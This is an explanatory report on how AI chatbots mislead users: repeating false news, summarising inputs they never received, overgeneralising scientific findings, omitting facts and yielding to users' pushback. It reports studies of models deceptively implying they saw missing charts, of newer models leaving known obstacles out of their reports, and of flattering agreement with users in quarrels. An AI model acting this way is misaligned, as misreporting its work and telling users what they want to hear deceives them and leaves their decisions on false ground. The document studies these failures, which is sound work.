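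Access to the web is one reason chatbots get news wrong. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims that are circulating. The Decoder reported that between August 2024 and August 2025 the share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links this to developers making the chatbots answer more prompts and letting them search the web. The end of refusals explains only part of the rise, because among replies that gave an answer, the share with the false claim still rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Presumably the chatbots were now also summarising unreliable pages, so even an accurate summary could repeat a false claim.

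Chatbots did better in a test a year later. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Because the claims and prompts differed from those of 2025, the two tests don't show how much any one model improved.

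Full Fact reached a more pessimistic conclusion that same August. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their own article and again afterwards. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors. Full Fact's published list has 39 entries, but several name more than one model, so it contains 67 wrong answers. Full Fact does not give the number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated from either figure.

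Of the 33 errors from before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video. Grok took a Gujarati community event in Blackburn for a council meeting. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, the opposite of the usual mistake. These errors resemble the inferences from wording and symptoms. A crowd in a hall does suggest a meeting, but the models treated suggestions like this as identifications. Google's image search had a similar weakness. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) found that the search's AI overviews failed on at least ten misleading clips.

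Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in Google's own tests. The first point is fair, at least for the two Gemini 2.5 models. The retest is much weaker evidence, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the relevant fact checks were already online. In Full Fact's own second round, every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair window corrected itself once a fact check had been published. But people tend to ask about breaking news before a fact check exists.

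### Files that never arrived

OpenAI raised a different objection, that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts and not the image or video files themselves. OpenAI considered this important for interpreting the results, and it may well be. ChatGPT claimed that a clip of a fire in Glasgow matched footage that an Israeli outlet had posted on a particular day in October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. If the model could not open the link, that would explain the error, but it would hardly excuse identifying a video it had never seen.

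A model can also summarize document text it never received. A scanned lease may contain no text that the software can extract, a link may lead to a login page, and a long file may lose its second half. The model then receives the user's question, perhaps a file name such as "lease_final.pdf", and no sign that anything is missing. It can still write a convincing summary, because most leases cover the deposit, repairs and notice. Many of its statements may be true of the missing lease, but none is faithful to it, because the model had no source text to support them.

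OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5 on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, after removing all the charts. According to OpenAI, o3 gave a deceptive reply 87% of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, here by implying that the model had looked at a chart. When OpenAI sabotaged the models' web-browsing tools, the rate of deceptive replies was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5.

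The improvement came from training in which OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting this. The missing-chart test closely resembles those tasks, so its results may overstate how readily GPT-5 admits that it can't complete other kinds of task. On AbstentionBench, where many questions are unanswerable or rest on false premises, the share of cases in which the model rightly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

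Later models have not improved in every respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the system card calls these "known obstacles". The word "known" makes this failure different from o3's, because a model that answers a question about an absent chart may be filling a gap, while a model that notices a missing file and doesn't report it is withholding information from the user.

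This matters more as people hand over whole folders instead of single letters. Suppose the tenant gives an agent three years of correspondence with the landlord, and the agent can open every file except a signed promise not to raise the rent before 2028. Its summary could be faithful to every letter it read and still lead the tenant to pay an increase they could have refused.

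## What is lost when a model simplifies?

Models can lose information even from documents they receive in full. Some loss is intended, because a summary has to leave things out. Writing "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction", or omitting the name of a statistical test, makes a text easier to read without changing its claim. Oversimplification changes the claim by dropping a qualification that the reader needed.

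### Three changes to one finding

Suppose an abstract, the short summary at the top of a research paper, ends like this (the trial is invented):

> Among 240 adults aged 65 to 80 with knee arthritis, 58% of those who took the drug for 12 weeks reported less pain, compared with 41% of those who took a placebo.

A chatbot could write: "In a 12-week trial of older people with arthritic knees, 58 in 100 had less pain on the drug, compared with 41 in 100 on a dummy pill." This leaves out the sample size and exact ages, but most readers would draw the same conclusion without them.

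Now suppose the model writes "The drug reduces pain in older people with arthritic knees." Linguists call this a generic, a statement about a whole category without a number or a word such as "some" or "most". The reader can no longer tell that 42% of the people on the drug reported no relief, or that 41% improved without it.

A second change turns the description into a recommendation: "Doctors should offer the drug to older people with arthritic knees." Whether they should depends on side effects, price and the alternatives, none of which the result covers.

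A third change removes any mention of the group in the trial, leaving "Doctors should offer the drug for pain." A 30-year-old with migraine might then think the trial studied people like them.

### How often models broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Coders classed a text as "generalised" if it stated any result as a generic claim, in the present tense or as a recommendation. They had no separate category for omitting the group studied, so "older people with arthritic knees benefit" and "people benefit" would count the same.

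The table shows how many of 100 texts, either medical abstracts or their summaries, contained a generalised conclusion. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Text | Plain request | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
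| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Each figure is the model's count minus the 20 abstracts that were already generalised. The 26% is for DeepSeek with the plain request, and the 73% is for Llama 3.3 with the accuracy prompt. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the top figure as the share of cases with "inaccurate conclusions", which is too broad because the researchers did not judge whether any conclusion was true.

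Asking for accuracy led five of the six models that received the prompt to produce generalised summaries more often. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have caused more of it, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt produced longer summaries. A single generalised conclusion was enough to class a whole summary as generalised, and a longer summary has more room for one.

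The Claude models did best, and none showed a statistically significant difference from the abstracts. That result makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet look better than it was, because it introduced a generalised conclusion in 22 summaries and removed one in only 2.

For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These did not differ significantly from the articles, whereas summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were much more often generalised. Both the paper and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* report that the models were about five times as likely as the experts to generalise. But that figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which is larger than the ratio of the frequencies when the outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had been generalised,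 about 68% of the models' would have been, a little over twice the share. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have generalised more often than they did.

### Evidence from newer models

All ten models are now old. The researchers tested the newest in March 2025, and no one seems to have published a replication on models from 2026. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably get the same generalisations, but his check was informal and used only one paper.

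The closest larger test measures certainty rather than scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain.

| Model | More certain than the source | Less certain than the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
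| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

Newer models evidently still change how firmly a finding is stated, but not always in the same direction. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, although it mostly strengthened them when it paraphrased radiology reports. These figures are rough because human raters agreed poorly about which text sounded more certain. The judge model matched the raters' average judgment better than a typical rater did.

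In the medical task, repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A finding that passes from a report to a summary to an email could therefore lose its "may", even if each model changes little.

### How people and models read generics

A generic does harm only if readers take it more broadly than the evidence allows. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate 18 research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each person saw some as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge. They also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

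On a five-point scale of how widely a claim applies, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", psychologists rated generics 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. Both models also rated generics as more credible than any human group did.

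The researchers then asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the generic statement, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, while DeepSeek usually agreed with the people.

A scientist may write a generic with limits in mind that a lay reader doesn't supply, so a model that adds generics makes such misreadings more likely. The ratings don't prove that this is why models write generics, since rating a sentence and summarising a paper are different tasks. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend putting results in the past tense, but this may help less than they hoped, because laypeople read past-tense conclusions as applying much more widely than the specialists did.

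### How broad should a summary be?

Grawitch objects that how broadly a summary should state a finding depends on the summary's purpose. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, while researchers use the discussion section to say what their results might mean. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, so treating every departure from the abstract's wording as an error confuses interpretation with exaggeration.

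Some of the study's medical examples support this objection. One abstract reported that obesity surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated with" but still limited the claim to adults with obesity. The researchers counted this as an overgeneralisation, but the change of tense would hardly mislead a patient.

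Simplifying a medical finding can remove details that readers need or change what the finding claims. A trial found that 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". That might be enough for a curious reader, but it omits the dose and duration, which a doctor needs, and the lack of effect on body mass index, which a family hoping for weight loss needs to know. In another abstract, surgeons concluded that a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries was safe and "could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "safe and effective", but a surgeon can complete a procedure successfully without it helping the patient.

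The researchers' coding can also miss the most serious part of a change. One abstract reported that, after diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The researchers list this as a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a causal claim.

Grawitch is therefore right that the percentages don't measure how often readers would be misled, but the objection is weaker as a defence of the models. Summaries of full articles, which include discussion sections, also generalised far more often than the articles themselves. And the request "summarise this" alone doesn't show whether the reader is curious or about to prescribe, so keeping the dose and the group is the safer default.

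### Omissions

Checking each claim against its source can catch an unsupported claim such as "safe and effective", but it won't reveal what the model left out, such as a side effect or, in the tenant's case, the renewal form.

Models may leave out information more often than they add unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patient records and flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements.

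Models that check other models' work are poor at finding omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and tested whether judge models rated the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, eight judge designs scored 0.79–0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues suggest that judges miss omissions because the question "is anything missing?" gives them no text to check.

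Their best remedy was to have the judge list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions still found only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes. Fox works at Composo, whose own judge was among those tested.

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so the harder problem is deciding which omissions matter. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record doctors would include in their own summaries. They then used it to flag important sentences missing from summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries, and at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as meaningful omissions. A system that used a language model to rate importance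 averaged 3.3. However, a detector trained on doctors' summaries will also learn to overlook whatever doctors usually leave out.

### Why models drop qualifications

Length limits are an obvious cause, but not the only one. A model can cut the invented abstract by a third by dropping "Among adults aged 65 to 80 with arthritis of the knee", and the sentence still reads well. But Belem and colleagues found that differences in length did not fully explain the rise in certainty, which also occurred when models paraphrased single sentences with no need to shorten them.

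Training may also reward readability. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that people in several studies tended to prefer models' summaries to human-written ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during post-training favour confident, widely applicable statements over precise but complicated ones. This is plausible, but neither their study nor Belem and colleagues' compared models before and after post-training.

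There is more direct evidence that models could learn the habit from scientists. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, and the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. A model trained on such writing would learn that a conclusion normally sounds like "parental warmth is protective".

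Models may be reinforcing the habit. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, though other changes in the field could have contributed.

Experiments with temperature give conflicting results. If broad or confident wording is a model's most likely continuation, setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, should produce more of it. Belem and colleagues found that this did increase certainty, but Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at temperature zero than at 0.7. The studies used different models and measured different things, so neither result settles the question.

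### One conventional reading

Simplification can also reduce how many interpretations a reader sees. If someone asks five chatbots why Hamlet delays and all five give grief as the reason, the chatbots may just be repeating the same conventional reading, possibly one from a single culture.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the replies into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of replies compared it to a weaver.

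Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate how similar the replies are. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of replies as a reference point, which score only 0.1–0.2, though they note that this is not a matched baseline. Two replies to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of pairs in the original data, so some convergence remains after this correction.

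Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled what each reply compared time to. In the original researchers' data, 90% of replies mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The metaphors therefore converged on one idea rather than two, though there were many rare alternatives. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study compared the models with people, so it is unclear whether models are more uniform. The effect could also be weaker or stronger when models interpret a text instead of writing a metaphor.

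Training could cause some of this sameness. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlated less with human ratings when people considered the replies about equally good. Part of that drop is a statistical artefact, because correlations shrink when scores barely vary. But if a reward model consistently scores one of several equally good answers highest, training will favour that answer.

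A different prompt can bring out some of the alternatives. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the instruction mainly shifted replies towards ideas the models already produced occasionally.

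## When does the user's own framing mislead the model?

Unlike the tenant in Wellington, who pasted in the landlord's letter, many people describe their situation in their own words, and the model usually has no other account to compare with theirs. It may then give careful advice based on a mistake, one side of a quarrel or a story that leaves out the deciding fact.

### False premises

Suppose the tenant writes: "Landlords here must give 90 days' notice of a rent increase, and mine gave less. How do I tell the agent that the increase is invalid?" The minimum is actually 60 days, and a letter that arrived in February gave at least 62 days' notice of the 1 May increase. A model that accepts the premise will write a useless objection, and the tenant may miss the 31 March deadline while waiting for an answer.

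In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in medicine. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented lab test, physical sign or disease, and had doctors check the cases. These inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay. One model described "Helkand Disease", also invented, as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

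Six models answered under ordinary settings, at temperature zero, and with a warning in the prompt. Under ordinary settings, the hallucination rate, meaning the share of replies that elaborated on the invented detail, ranged from 50% to 82.7% (Medical Economics, 2025). The warning cut the average rate across the six models from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. The paper's abstract applies almost the same range to all the prompting methods, which can't be right given GPT-4o's 23% with the warning. Temperature zero made no significant difference, so random sampling doesn't explain the errors.

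A newer model did no better. Respan (2026), a vendor that markets safeguards to builders of healthcare AI, cites a follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine* in which GPT-5 had a rate of 65% on the same test, against 53% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had found GPT-5 much more accurate than o3 on ordinary requests, so a model's factual accuracy can apparently improve without it getting better at questioning what users tell it.

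Tests that ask a model to explain something that doesn't exist are easy to score, because any explanation must be unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used 45 such items in a test of orthodontic advice. They object to treating all the resulting errors as equal, since a clinician acting on an invented treatment protocol is quite different from one looking up an invented citation.

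Models sometimes accept a user's false premise even when they have the knowledge to spot the mistake. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this with 50 common drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly. Each request made sense only if the two names meant different drugs, much like asking for a leaflet that tells patients to switch from Panadol to paracetamol, its active ingredient. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied all 50 times. When the prompt said that they could refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the requests and GPT-4o rejected 31.

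Models do much better with famous falsehoods. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. The training text is full of rebuttals of vaccine myths but presumably contained nothing about serum neurostatin, the blood test that researchers invented for their study. The myths were also the subject of the conversation, while the fake blood test was one detail in a case about something else. The tenant's 90 days are closer to the blood test in both respects.

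The style of a false claim may also affect whether a model accepts it. Eyal Klang, a senior researcher on a later study of health misinformation, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that models can treat confident medical language as true by default. A model summarizing a hospital discharge note could then present a made-up recommendation from it as standard care.

### Pushback

A model may also start with the right answer and drop it when the user objects, which is the classic form of sycophancy. UNESCO and University College London tested this for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at COP31 in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with plain disagreement, then with a claim to expertise and finally with fabricated evidence, and every model gave way. Heath's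 *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. The share of all challenged answers that changed at that point is smaller. For example, if a model gave 90 correct answers and abandoned 33 of them, about 26 would change at the first objection, or 29% of the answers challenged. That is still troubling, because the first objection contained no evidence. Changing an answer because of a fabricated study is a more forgivable mistake, since a model without search may be unable to check the study.

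The finding that every model gave way is weaker than it sounds, because a model would count even if it yielded on only one question. The two news accounts also differ on how far the models went. Heath reports that every model eventually confirmed false statements, while Global Issues reports that some could be pushed into claiming, for example, that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

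*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) describes a study of seven models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements that the user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which fits the contrast between vaccine myths and invented blood tests. Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, so the user's final answer depended on when they stopped asking.

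The study ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most persuadable model, but mostly because it tended to reply sarcastically and the researchers couldn't interpret its answers reliably, so the ranking is weak evidence of how easily it is persuaded. All seven models are well out of date, although the climate study suggests that newer models still have the problem.

### Updating on evidence or giving way

A model that never changed its answer would pass every test of whether it gives in to pushback, but it would be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake. If a chatbot tells the tenant that the form is due on 15 April and the tenant replies that the letter gives 31 March, the chatbot should change its answer at once.

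A user's objection can be weak evidence that an answer is wrong, even when the user gives no reason. Suppose users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. If a model's confidence in its answer was 90%, an objection lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 9:3, or 75%. The model should keep the answer but express less confidence in it. If its confidence was only 60%, the odds fall from 3:2 to 3:6, or 33%, and it should look for a better answer. Repeating the objection adds almost no evidence, because the user has offered no new reason.

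A good test therefore has to challenge wrong answers as well as right ones. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* did this with 237 questions and three rounds of challenges. The paper's published counts make it possible to work out how many answers of each kind the models changed:

| Model | Right answers changed after one challenge | Wrong answers changed after one challenge | Right to wrong after three | Wrong to right after three |
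|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 56 of 205 (27%) | 19 of 32 (59%) | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 47 of 192 (24%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 38 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 46 of 166 (28%) | 39 of 71 (55%) | 41 | 18 |
| Sider Fusion | 27 of 142 (19%) | 53 of 95 (56%) | 27 | 25 |

All four models were roughly two to three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so they weren't simply obeying the user. Their scores still fell. Gemini's fell the most, by 33 answers, largely because it started with the most right answers. A fall in accuracy under pressure therefore can't show by itself how sycophantic a model is. In a test that challenges only right answers, such as the climate study, any change counts as a failure.

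The nursing test leaves out two useful comparisons. Replies vary from run to run, so researchers should repeat the question without any objection to see how many answers change anyway. They should also vary the quality of the evidence. A model that updates properly will respond more to a correct quotation from the letter than to "I don't think that's right", and it will not respond more to the fifth complaint than to the first.

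Models also made the opposite error, rejecting true corrections, in a test of invented scenes from films and novels. A researcher writing in Stuff (2026) had asked ChatGPT about a scene with a Hitler reference in *Good Will Hunting*, and the model confidently described one, though no such scene exists. The researcher's group then tested five leading models and found that they might keep defending such falsehoods when challenged with facts. Claude was the most resistant to falsehoods, and Gemini and DeepSeek were the least. Models tend to place more confidence in an answer that appears to be their own, which could be part of the reason. But in the Arizona study, four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. Three of those four, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are ordinary chat models of the same generation as the ones that gave in to users in other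 tests, so they may accept corrections partly because they tend to accept whatever they are told.

### One side of a quarrel

If the tenant complains that the landlord is being unreasonable, the model can't settle the matter by recalling a fact. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to approve of users' actions and self-image "social sycophancy". They tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

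Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of general requests for advice, and the models' rate was apparently 47 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 47% of actions involving things like deception, irresponsibility or self-harm. Both of the models' rates exclude replies that neither explicitly approved nor explicitly disapproved. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions counted, so it explicitly approved in roughly one reply in ten. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold when they include implicit approval.

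Reddit voters are not an authority on ethics. The researchers say the human answers probably reflect American norms, and a model may also adjust its advice to a nationality the user mentions. One way to test whether a model favors the user, without deciding who was right, is to tell the same story from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 conflicts, each told once by the person readers had cleared and once by the person they had blamed. A model that clears both is favoring whoever tells the story. The main exception is a conflict in which the model consistently judges that nobody did anything wrong.

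A model that sides with the user in a quarrel can make the user less willing to make amends with the other person. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight rounds of chat. The sycophantic version of the model endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and the other version was adjusted not to. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the other version, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read a made-up conflict and a single reply, and the differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

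The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. But neither experiment had a group that got no advice, so some of the gap could come from the critical replies making people more contrite. The participants also only stated their intentions, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

### Advice without the missing facts

The tenant asks, "Should I return the renewal form?" Returning it saves $2,600 if they stay another year, but only about $435 if they plan to leave at the end of June, and then it might also commit them to months of rent on an empty flat. A tenant who plans to leave may not think to say so, just as patients leave out symptoms they don't know are important. A model that answers "Yes, return it by 31 March" may therefore give expensive advice even though it read the letter correctly.

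There is little direct evidence on how often models fail to ask for missing information, and common ways of scoring advice can hide the failure. In the study of social sycophancy, a reply that only asked for more information would presumably not have been counted, because it neither approved nor disapproved. Cheng and colleagues note that when a user writes "I think X. What should I do?", a model that goes straight to suggestions has implicitly accepted X. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the same line of work, found that models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to open-ended questions, significantly more often than people did. That figure doesn't measure how often models fail to ask, though a model that treats the user's account as complete is presumably less likely to ask about what is missing.

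The way tests are usually scored probably discourages questions for the same reason that it discourages "I don't know". A benchmark that grades one reply to one prompt gives no credit for asking when the tenant plans to move out. Still, only questions whose answers would change the advice are worth a user's time. A model can often avoid the delay of asking by giving a conditional answer, such as "Return the form if you are staying, but check the length of the new term first if you might leave."

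### Warmth and the reward for agreement

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier manner makes a model less accurate. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly without changing its content. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten replies.

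The researchers compared the warm models with the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical questions, with and without a personal remark or a false belief in the user's message. The paper's abstract says that warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The averages in its results, which come from several separate analyses, are all near the bottom of that range or below it:

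| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. But most of the loss of accuracy occurred even when the user expressed no feeling or belief. Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong answer to a plain trivia question doesn't flatter anyone.

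Fine-tuning on any content can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Together these controls make a good case that warmth was responsible. The size of the effect in commercial chatbots is less certain, because their developers use more elaborate training and may correct for it.

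A simpler explanation for agreement is that people rate it more highly. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. If post-training rewards the replies people prefer, it will reward agreement, even when nobody at the company wants it. Someone who has just been told they were right about a quarrel can't easily tell that the advice was bad, and they rate it before seeing any consequences.

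But agreement with false beliefs also rose in the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained without collecting ratings. They suggest that in human writing, warmth often goes with softened truths and white lies, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. Preference ratings could then strengthen a habit the model had already learned in pretraining. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality, in a product used by millions, because the model had become too sycophantic.

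## Whose values shape the advice, and who gets worse answers?

Suppose the tenant in Wellington has Samoan parents who want their child to move back in, and asks a chatbot whether to do that or pay the extra $50 a week. One reply might weigh the rent, the commute and the tenant's independence. Another might start with what the parents need. The replies reflect different assumptions about what adult children owe their families, though neither contains a factual mistake.

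If a model gave the tenant the right deadline for the renewal form in English but the wrong one in Samoan, the Samoan answer would be worse regardless of anyone's values. Researchers can detect that kind of inequality with an answer key. To measure a bias in values, they first have to decide what to compare the advice with, and they usually choose opinion surveys.

### Survey answers and distance from the United States

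Researchers most often use the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples in dozens of countries about family, religion, politics and morals. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues put the survey's questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries.

For each country, the researchers calculated how closely the model's answers tracked people's average answers. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the model answered like its people, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries that had a measure of cultural distance. Resemblance correlated even more strongly with the UN's Human Development Index (0.85), so it is hard to say whether the model resembled Americans in particular or people in rich countries generally. According to IT Brief New Zealand,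 the results changed little when the researchers used newer models and asked in Spanish.

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, though, and a model's survey answers may differ from the advice it gives.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested advice directly by putting ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the user hates the degree their parents chose and paid for, and in another, the user feels nothing for the person their family wants them to marry. The prompts covered ten countries and were written in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". The models gave 840 replies in total.

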